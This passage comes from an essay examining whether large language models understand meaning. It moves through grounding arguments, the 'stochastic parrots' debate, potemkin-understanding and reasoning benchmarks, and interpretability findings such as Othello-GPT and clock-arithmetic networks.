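Coelho Mollo and Millière look for grounding in those internal states. For them, the kind that matters is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Other writers use "grounding" for a link between a word and a sensory image, between a word and other words, between what two speakers take each other to mean, or between a word and a database entry. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that none of these solves Harnad's problem, because each connects one representation to another. Even Harnad's own solution has this defect, since tying "football" to a stored image of a kick does not explain what makes the image about kicking.

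On the view Rhee explains, an internal state must meet two conditions to have meaning. The state must carry information about a thing because of some causal connection to it, and a history of selection must have given the state the job of carrying that information. The second condition is needed because things often carry information without having that job. For example, a doctor can tell from the noise a heart makes how fast it is beating, but the heart's function is to pump blood, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

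A model's weights are causally connected to coconuts through people and the texts they write. Training can also give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, much as natural selection gives biological traits their functions. Later training does this more easily than next-token prediction, which rewards a model for matching a text whether or not the text is true. When people rate a model's answers and prefer the accurate ones, training preserves internal states partly because they help the model get things right. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some models trained on human feedback can have internal states and outputs that are about the world, but they explicitly don't claim that such models understand anything.

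Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reply to several of these defences in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They argue that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. In their view, people connected the word "Paris" to the city by visiting it, mapping it and holding one another to account for what they said about it. A model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which isn't the same as learning that Paris is the capital. If an internal state of the model tracks a feature of the world, it does so only because the training text already did. They apply the same reasoning to conceptual roles, which rest on experience and social practice in people but not in models.

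Both sides agree that a model's words are connected to the world through human writers, but they disagree about whether such a connection is the model's own. People also rely on inherited connections, since nobody alive has met Napoleon. But someone who reads about Napoleon has seen other men, hats and horses, whereas a model trained only on text has inherited all its connections. This difference recalls Harnad's dictionary, but it doesn't show that a system needs first-hand contact with some things before its words can refer to anything. Van Duijn and colleagues report the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's suggestion that researchers settle the question by checking whether models' representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

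### Meaning as use

Another way to resist premise 1 is to hold, following Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a word is its use. A model has seen more uses of most words than any person has. The linguist J. R. Firth wrote that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps", and the training of language models might seem to prove him right. The computer scientist Christopher Manning argues that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has already grasped part of what the word means.

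Durt objects that this works only for people who already know what an oboe is. He adds that Wittgenstein meant far more by "use" than the distribution of words in texts. Bender and Koller likewise argue that people use language to communicate with other people, and a collection of text records only the words.

Floridi and colleagues discuss Reto Gubelmann's argument that a model corrected by human judges during training takes part in a practice with norms, and so has meaning in Wittgenstein's sense. They answer with the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that using a concept means being able to give reasons for what one says, ask others for theirs, and be held responsible. When a model receives a low score, training adjusts its weights, but the model doesn't consider whether the criticism was fair, and nobody holds it responsible for what it said.

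Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that whenever a person and a model exchange messages, only the person judges whether an answer is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it matters only if a person takes it up. Fenoglio insists that no behaviour could show that a model had come to share the person's role, because that role depends on its position in a practice and not on what it can do, so more capable models would be in the same position.

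This is convincing as an account of responsibility. If the bookkeeper files a return on the chatbot's advice and the advice is wrong, the tax office will hold her responsible. But no behaviour could reveal the difference, so it cannot help her predict whether the advice is wrong. The difference also depends on both what models are and what people decide to do with them, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a different standing.

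### What images, tools and feedback change

Bender and Koller aimed their argument at systems trained only to predict text. They said that a model could in principle learn meaning from form combined with something else. They saw an early case of this in their Java example, because some of the code on GitHub consists of tests that state what a program should return for a given input, and a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding.

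Bender and Koller (2020) define the meaning of a program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. A spreadsheet formula is a small program, so the meaning of =SUMIF(B2:B40,"paid",C2:C40) is the total it returns for each way of filling in the cells. Current training connects formulas to these totals through reinforcement learning with verifiers and tools that run the code. By their definition, a model trained this way can learn what SUMIF means. Floridi and colleagues would say that the result of running a tool is only more content for the model to process. This objection is weak for a formula, because a formula is only about the values in cells.

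The word "paid" is different, since it concerns money that changed hands outside the spreadsheet. Images might help with such words, at least those for things a camera can record. Bender and Koller thought a model given text and separate photographs still couldn't count the jumping dogs in a picture, because nothing connected the words to the pictures. Developers have since trained models on pictures paired with captions, and these models can answer such questions. In a May 2026 post, Bender conceded that models of images and text may meet the 2020 definition in a very thin sense, but she doesn't think this makes their text trustworthy. She and Koller had already warned readers in 2020 not to confuse what a speaker means with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or lie. For example, a model that has connected "coconut" to pictures of coconuts could still write that they grow underground.

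Opinions differ on how much images matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, because an image inside a model is another representation that has to be connected to the world. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) also argues that a system doesn't need a body, and that intelligence requires grounding, which can come from the text itself or from labels that people supply.

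Floridi and colleagues are stricter. They hold that a photograph is something people made, and that even a robot handling objects only processes sensor data, without the experience that grounds human concepts. They cite work by Jones, Bergen and Trott in which models trained on images as well as text differed from people in judging what one can do with an object. That limitation is real but empirical, and better training might remove it. The objection to sensor data is different, because the human brain also sees only through signals that the eyes produce from light. If the difference is that people experience what they see, then what is missing is consciousness, and adding cameras would not supply it. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious whether a rich enough connection between senses and movement could one day amount to grounding.

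### What the argument implies about competence

If Bender and Koller are right that a model trained only on text learns no meaning, such a model couldn't pick out the coconut, describe a photograph or do anything else that requires matching words to things in front of it. But it might still be good at producing text. Bender and Koller accept this for translation. They say that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages translated as accurately as other systems, the "perhaps surprising consequence" would be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding either language.

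Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain how people can learn from words that mean nothing. A chatbot asked whether any mammals can fly may answer that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, no fact determines which kind of bat the answer concerns. The reader assumes it is the animal, because the answer would otherwise be absurd, and so forms a true belief. They call this ersatz meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. If they are right, the bookkeeper can produce a correct spreadsheet by pretending in the same way.

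Floridi and colleagues argue that models will inevitably state falsehoods, because a system without its own access to the world cannot tell what is true from what merely sounds likely. Their formal definition of an error doesn't support such a strong claim. For a given question h, P_human(h) is the set of statements that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound when P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), meaning that the reliable texts support everything in it. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy. The payments company Klarna's chatbot also failed when it helped someone write Python code, even if the code was correct, because nothing in the company's documents supported it.

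Floridi and colleagues include direct experience of the world elsewhere in their framework, but it is not part of this test. A model can therefore pass without such experience, and having it does not guarantee a pass. To show that errors are inevitable, they would need to add that only experience can make a system prefer true statements to likely ones. Rewarding correct answers and checking sources both do this to some extent.

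The octopus example is still a useful warning about situations nobody has described in words. When the bookkeeper asks about the customer's deposit, the chatbot can draw only on what the tax authorities have published and what she types. Neither includes the customer's call on Tuesday to cancel, or the refund a colleague has already sent. An accountant advising her by email wouldn't know about these events either, even if his words were well grounded, but he might think to ask about them.

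## What it means to say that a model only imitates

The friend might put the complaint another way and say that the chatbot only imitates people who know spreadsheets. This could mean any of four things, each needing its own evidence:

- The chatbot repeats text from its training data. Anyone with access to the data could check this by searching for the formula.
- It recombines pieces of that text. A search can't settle this, because every new sentence consists of old words. One would have to know which pieces the model had and what it built from them.
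- It succeeds only on requests close to ones it has seen. The test is to change the request and see when the answers go wrong.
- It has no communicative intent, which means that it isn't trying to tell her anything. What counts as evidence depends on what an intention is, and correct formulas hardly bear on it.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A plagiarist repeats other people's text and intends to communicate with it, while a chess program can find a move that nobody has played without intending to communicate anything. The claims also have different consequences for the bookkeeper. A chatbot that could only repeat would fail when she needed a formula that nobody had published, and one that depended on familiar cases would fail when her spreadsheet was unusual enough, but she could not predict any particular mistake from a lack of communicative intent.

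### The "stochastic parrots" passage

People who make any of these claims often call language models stochastic parrots. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on whether language models can be too big. Most of the paper is about the energy that training uses, datasets too large to document, the prejudices models learn from them, and the research effort that goes into beating benchmarks. The models it discusses, such as GPT-3, came before ChatGPT.

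The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage about readers. When we read something, we form an idea of who wrote it and what they meant, even if nobody meant anything. Bender and colleagues therefore say that the coherence we find in a model's text is "in the eye of the beholder". They describe the model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed, guided by probabilities (hence "stochastic") and without reference to meaning. They worry about what happens when people forget this. In one of their examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

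The passage therefore describes models as recombining text without communicative intent. It doesn't say that they merely repeat what they have read, although people often use the phrase that way. Millière and Buckner also read the passage as mainly a point about meaning rather than memorisation.

Two of the paper's authors returned to the phrase in 2026. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post from May, Bender (2026) says that the phrase describes text generators and is neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis. Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell", says in a post of her own that the phrase was never about AI as a whole. A chess program, for example, is AI on most definitions but generates no text. Bender has a further reason not to describe AI as a whole, since she argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies.

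Critics object that if no result could refute the description "stochastic parrot", it doesn't show what a model can or can't do. If a model proves a theorem, someone attached to the phrase can say that a parrot has proved a theorem. Bender answers that the phrase was never a hypothesis. That is fair if the phrase only classifies models, because good performance doesn't refute a classification, just as swimming well doesn't stop whales from being mammals. But people who cite the phrase as a reason to expect bad answers are treating it as a hypothesis, so they can't use this defence. They need a separate argument, such as the one about the octopus, or evidence of failures.

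The phrase isn't entirely neutral either. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender calls it a way to "make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding", which is a claim others can deny. The 2021 paper also makes a stronger claim about performance, that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". It supports this with experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from test questions and showed that the models had been relying on them. Those experiments could have turned out differently, and they concerned models that are now very old.

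Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, think the whole exchange misses the point. They criticise both those who use the parrot metaphor to dismiss the models and those who soften their criticism whenever the models improve. In their view, the important questions are what kind of process is involved and who is harmed by it, and the metaphor, used precisely, describes what people give up when they delegate thinking. The bookkeeper may indeed never learn to write a formula if she always asks for one, but she still needs to know whether the formula is right.

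### Whether a model means to tell anyone anything

Bender and colleagues argue that a model's text can't come from an intention to communicate, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through the passage sentence by sentence, sympathetically but with some doubts. One easy rebuttal is that the training data consist largely of people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio replies that the data preserve the outward form of sharing but not the intention behind it, since "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". Salvaggio has more trouble accepting that the generated text doesn't rest on any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies train their models on people's ratings of answers and so fit the text to an imagined reader. *On Flocks*, an earlier post from the same newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, moves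 away from the parrot description for systems of agents.

The 2021 paper suggests testing for intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it says. But a speaker can intend to communicate without being held accountable in this way, as a toddler does when she asks for juice.

A functionalist would instead look for evidence such as an internal state that selects words because of their likely effect on the reader. Millière and Buckner mention work by Nuhu Osman Attah, who argues on functionalist grounds that the architecture of language models can support communicative intentions. Whether a particular model has them would then depend on its internal workings, and the bookkeeper's formula would add up the right rows either way.

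### From "trained to predict words" to "only predicts words"

Another route to "it only imitates" starts from how developers make the models:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. So all it does is predict tokens.
3. So it cannot reason, or do anything else that takes more than prediction.

Step 2 is the redescription fallacy, the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Millière and Buckner point to a comparison with natural selection. Selection favoured bats that left more descendants, and bats acquired echolocation because it helped them survive and breed. Describing a bat only as leaving descendants omits its ability to locate a moth by its echo. Similarly, a network that must predict the number after "34,957 + 70,764 =" will do better if it can add, so training on prediction may produce a network that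 adds.

Millière and Buckner note that researchers can often trace an ability to the training data after the fact. If the data include records of thousands of chess games, it isn't very mysterious that the model produces plausible chess moves. Exposing the fallacy doesn't show whether a model that gets a sum right has added the numbers or seen the sum before.

Some arguments from training or design are also legitimate. Mathematicians can prove, without training a model, that a given kind of transformer cannot solve certain problems unless people change its design or how they run it. The argument that text contains only form, and so can't teach meaning, isn't an example of the fallacy either. It relies on an assumption about what meaning is, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute that assumption.

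### Repeating and recombining text

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. Bender and colleagues cite a demonstration that people can extract memorised personal information from a model, and that larger models are more vulnerable. But Millière and Buckner cite later findings that models can memorise only a limited amount, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Models therefore do more than repeat, as the impossible size of Block's table already suggested.

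Novelty alone is a low standard, however, because random typing also produces strings that nobody has written before. The bookkeeper's formula might be new only because nobody else had her data in those rows. Evidence against mere recombination has to show that a model got something right that the pieces in its training data didn't already determine.

Controlled training can provide such evidence. An English verb agrees with its subject, not with the nearest noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent. Such text fits both rules equally well, because the nearest noun is always the subject. Millière and Buckner report that the models still applied the correct rule to new sentences in which many words separated the subject from its verb.

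A defender of the recombination claim could say that the models had still recombined something, perhaps grammatical patterns. The claim then depends on how large the pieces are. It is false if they are whole sentences, and if they are words, it is true of everyone who speaks. If they are patterns and methods, it may be true of models, but it is also true of much human work, including most mathematical proofs. People who make this last claim usually want to know how far from familiar problems the methods still work.

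### Success near familiar cases

Statisticians distinguish between interpolation, or making predictions for cases similar to those in the training data, and extrapolation, or making predictions for cases unlike them. According to Millière and Buckner, the more sophisticated sceptics grant that models do more than memorise, but say that they succeed mostly by interpolation. These sceptics point to models that solve advanced mathematical problems but fail on variations of trick questions like "What is heavier: a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers?" They say a model that had understood the problem could still solve it after a trivial change.

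People also reason less well when the content of a problem is unfamiliar. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do much better when the rule is about under-age drinking than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, and the models were less confident on the problems that took people longer. A model that does worse on unfamiliar material may therefore still be able to reason. Its errors remain a problem for anyone who relies on its answers, particularly if it fails where a person wouldn't.

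*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) looks for dependence on familiar cases across 52 benchmarks used to evaluate three families of models. Scores rise until a benchmark becomes too easy, then generally drop when developers move on to a harder one. The paper takes this as a sign that the models haven't mastered reasoning. But a drop is informative only if the new benchmark requires the same ability as the old one. Students who move from school algebra to a university course also get lower marks, and this doesn't show that they had only imitated algebra.

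### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) designed such a comparison in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors from a distance. They start from the premise that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the mistake.

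"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" formally defines what it means to appear to understand a concept without understanding it. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible haikus and possible definitions of "haiku". An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid or not, and f* is the correct one. A keystone S is a smallest set of strings for which any human interpretation that matches f* on all of S must equal f*. A system has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f matches f* on all of S but f ≠ f*. If models can misunderstand in ways that people can't, they can pass an exam designed for people without understanding the concept.

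The main experiment used definitions as the keystone. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They then tried to apply the concepts by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. Their definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, which corresponds to about 28% wrong answers.

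Researchers also tested whether the models' responses were consistent. A model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it was one. GPT-4o's responses conflicted about 32% of the time, and those of o3-mini, a model trained to reason in steps, less than 2%. In another test, a model wrote and answered its own questions and later graded the answers. One question asked how two people are related if the grandfather of one person's father and the grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. The model correctly answered "third cousins", but later marked that answer wrong.

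A LessWrong forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the paper's central assumption is wrong about people, because students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. It also objects that the experiment had no human comparison group and that the scaling makes the numbers look worse. The objection to scaling is right for classification, but the post also halves the production and editing figures, although the paper says that only the classification figures were scaled.

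The lack of a comparison with people is the more serious defect. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would give these combinations of answers, and support this with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. They do show that requiring some correct classifications as well as a definition makes later success only modestly more likely. This answers the worry that a definition alone was too easy a keystone, but it doesn't tell us how students would do. Even the LessWrong post guesses that people would make fewer errors than the models. If so, a good definition was weaker evidence of skill from one of these models than from a person, though not necessarily worthless.

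### The same idea with newer models

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the idea to five models from a later generation: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3 that does not involve playing a game. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A person who has worked out the rule can normally use it in other ways, so the models also had to write the rule as a program, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it.

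The models scored between 63% and 89% on the ordinary puzzles, but passed all five additional tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Their ranking also changed, with Kimi K2.5 solving the fewest ordinary puzzles but passing all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5.

Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model that passed each of five unrelated tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and gave it five more attempts in two ways. Trying five different tests once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating one test five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures. When GPT-5.4 went through all 400 puzzles twice, it passed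 all five tests on 185 puzzles the first time and 188 the second, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Much of what looks like a failure to understand the rule may therefore be inconsistency between attempts.

Beger and colleagues put more weight on another result. When a model wrote a correct program for the rule but got one of the other tests wrong, the program and the wrong answer agreed only 21% of the time. They conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. That is true, but the figure is less surprising than it sounds, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. It would be more useful to know how often a model that writes a correct program gets another test wrong.

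The best evidence for dependence on familiar cases comes from 50 puzzles that the team made by hand. The models had probably been trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but they couldn't have been trained on these. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of them. The models were especially bad at spotting wrong answers that people had made or designed, and accepted 47% to 71% of them as correct. But the new puzzles were also harder, and the team had checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each one in the ordinary way. Nobody knows how often people would pass all five tests. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and all five models are older than the ones that did so well on ARC-AGI-3 in the autumn.

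### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It kept the rules of each puzzle fixed and made the puzzle longer, rather than changing the kind of task. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks.

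The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025. Writing out their reasoning helped on puzzles of medium length, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain length. Near that length, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. A person who understands the procedure could keep applying it for as long as her patience lasted, so the researchers doubted that the models were following a procedure.

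Alex Lawsen replied within days that the experiment had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure of reasoning. A solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves. At ten tokens a move, listing them would take more than 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could output, and some of their answers included a statement that they were stopping for this reason. Some of the river crossings, those with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, had no solution, but the scoring still counted the models as failing. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they did well.

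These criticisms explain the models' failures on the longest puzzles, but not their other failures. The models were already failing at Towers of Hanoi with around ten discs, where the list of moves would have fitted comfortably. They also made mistakes within a few moves on small river crossings that can be solved. Most likely, the models knew the method but couldn't carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake, and had seen far fewer river crossings of this kind than Towers of Hanoi. That would limit what they could do unaided and, in part, how far they could go beyond familiar puzzles.

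There is better evidence that a model's written reasoning can be imitation in some sense. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. Models trained on nonsensical steps sometimes even did better. In a person's written proof, each line normally depends on the one before. A model's steps may look similar without contributing to the answer in the same way, so the answer still needs checking even when the explanation is tidy.

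Lawsen's request for a program resembles what the bookkeeper did at the start. She asked the chatbot for a formula, and the spreadsheet did the adding. If she had pasted in 39 rows and asked for the total, the chatbot might have made a mistake partway through.

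## What the inner workings of models show about understanding

The people who trained the bookkeeper's chatbot couldn't tell her how it would add those 39 rows, because they wrote only the training procedure and the chatbot learned its method during training. Anthropic says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by identifying the parts of a network that cause a given behaviour. Their results matter most on the representational account, where understanding depends on how a system reaches its answers.

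### Reading activations and changing them

Each text a model processes produces its own pattern of numbers inside the network, called activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model tracks if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Millière and Buckner explain that the researchers need to establish both that the activations carry this information and that the model uses it.

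To test whether the activations carry the subject's grammatical number, the researchers record them for many sentences and train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. A linear probe multiplies the activations x by a list of weights w and adds a constant b. If w · x + b is positive, the probe classifies the subject as plural, and if it is negative, as singular. As a made-up example with only two activations, let w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Activations of (1.2, 0.4) score 1.5 (plural), and activations of (0.3, 0.6) score −0.5 (singular). If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information.

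A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) imagine a network trained on a board game whose activations contain only a record of the moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules and work out the position from that record, even if the network had never done so. Probes can also detect something other than what they were meant to detect. Millière and Buckner cite probes that supposedly detected whether a model represented a statement as true, but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

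Researchers test whether a model uses information in its activations by changing the activations and checking the output. After "the keys to the cabinet", a model should write "are". If researchers change only whether the activations represent the subject as singular or plural, and the model then writes "is", it was relying on that information. Similarly, a bookkeeper can read a tax rate in a spreadsheet cell, but she has to change it to see whether any formula depends on it.

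### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, by means of an internal state that responds to all of them.
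- State-of-the-world understanding connects things with the facts about them, and may keep up as those facts change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, so that the system no longer has to store each fact separately.

These definitions don't include life or experience, so a reader who thinks understanding requires either can still use the levels to classify what researchers have found.

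### One feature for many descriptions

Text about the Golden Gate Bridge may name it, call it San Francisco's most famous landmark, or describe it in Japanese. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3 Sonnet for features that these descriptions have in common. A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations. A network has far more features than neurons, so the features overlap. To separate them, the researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the activations from a few entries in a very long list.

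One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked, but when the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

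The answer is absurd, but it shows that the feature influences what the model writes. This matters because sparse autoencoders sometimes pick out mere statistical artefacts. Beckmann and Queloz count the feature as a functional counterpart of a concept. It is at least good evidence that the model doesn't treat the descriptions as unrelated strings of words.

### A board in a network that had seen only moves

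The standard example of an internal state that keeps track of a changing situation comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". It never received the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

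The network nearly always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of the training data. Games with that opening made up a quarter of all possible games. Linear probes did badly at identifying black and white discs, but more complicated probes identified the state of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Those probes might have been working out the state of the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes succeeded if they classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

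Both teams also changed the activations that represented the state of a square, and the network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. It was therefore using its representation of the board, and not just a record of the moves. It seemed to rely on that representation less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough when few empty squares remained.

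### Addition on a clock face

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues also supplied the best-known example of principled understanding by training a tiny network on clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. Their clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 became 126 − 113 = 13.

There are 12,769 such sums, and the researchers kept some out of the training data. At first the network memorised the sums it saw and did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method over a stored table. The network had at first worked like the imaginary program LOOK-UP, but now worked more like EQUATION.

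The method it found treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes a = 270° and 5 becomes b = 150°. The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which give a position on a circle, and combines them using two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

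The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, which represents 2. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because a full turn around the circle returns to the same point.

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 both score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours the neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles that turn at different speeds (the actual network used five). If a second circle turns five times as fast as the first, each hour is 150° on it, so 1 and 3 score −0.87 there and 0 in total. The correct answer's total is 2, and no other hour's total is more than 1.

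The researchers disabled parts of the network at different stages of training and saw this method form and the memorised answers fade. This network and Othello-GPT show that training on prediction can produce an internal map or a general method. But each learned a single task with fixed rules, so the results may not apply to the bookkeeper's chatbot, which has to deal with tax law.

### What researchers have found in large models

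*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps between particular prompts and answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the results, when the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words became active before it began the line that would end with one of them. It answered some questions by combining separately stored facts. The same features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network put the answer into a particular language.

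Beckmann and Queloz describe further results from 2025. One feature responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks how close it is to the end of a line by rotating its representation of the number of characters, a method that resembles the clock. Larger and more recent language models trained on Othello developed internal representations of the board much like the original model's.

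In 2026 Adam Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein think that oracles and sparse autoencoders partly answer the worry that a model may carry information it doesn't use. This is less convincing for oracles, because an oracle is itself a trained model and might work out something that the model under study never did. Researchers would still have to change the activations to check.

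These results make it hard to argue that large models contain only statistics about which words occur together. But the results cover only selected prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is much older than the models that solved most of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Good predictions without a map or a law

The model trained on Manhattan directions, whose output implied an impossible street map, shows how misleading a successful probe can be. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the model in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). A probe could identify the current intersection from each version's activations more than 90% of the time, so every version seemed to track its location.

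The researchers then compared pairs of routes that had reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same turns are possible from there whichever route was taken, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations for both. The version trained on shortest routes did so for only about 10% of the pairs. When the researchers gave each turn it chose a 1% chance of being swapped for another legal turn, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, the share fell to 8%.

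Another version, trained on random walks through the city, did much better. Even when the researchers randomly swapped half its turns, 97% of its routes remained valid. Yet the map they reconstructed from its directions still contained impossible streets. A few slips couldn't explain this, because correct directions with errors added at the same rate produced a far better map. An incoherent map is therefore a reason to test a model on detours, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will fail.

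The same group applied the detour test to Li's two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games played almost perfectly whatever the detour, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is a problem for Beckmann and Queloz's argument. They cite the championship version as evidence of an integrated grasp of the board because its choices depended on squares all over it, but that evidently didn't make it more reliable.

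Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could go from making good predictions to learning the law behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be, and Isaac Newton later explained their orbits by a force that also governs other things. The researchers trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

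They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that fitted best was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Four other samples each gave a different formula, and all five formulas were meaningless.

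A planet's own mass barely affects its path, so the network may not have been able to work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two correct force values from each system in the test. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still nonsense. Other researchers had recovered Newton's law of gravity in 2023 with a network that had his laws of motion built into its design, so not all networks fail this way. But the failure shows that a network can make excellent predictions without having a general law.

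Large language models showed a similar weakness in the 2024 study. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle whose clues determined who sat where. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. Newer models may be more consistent.

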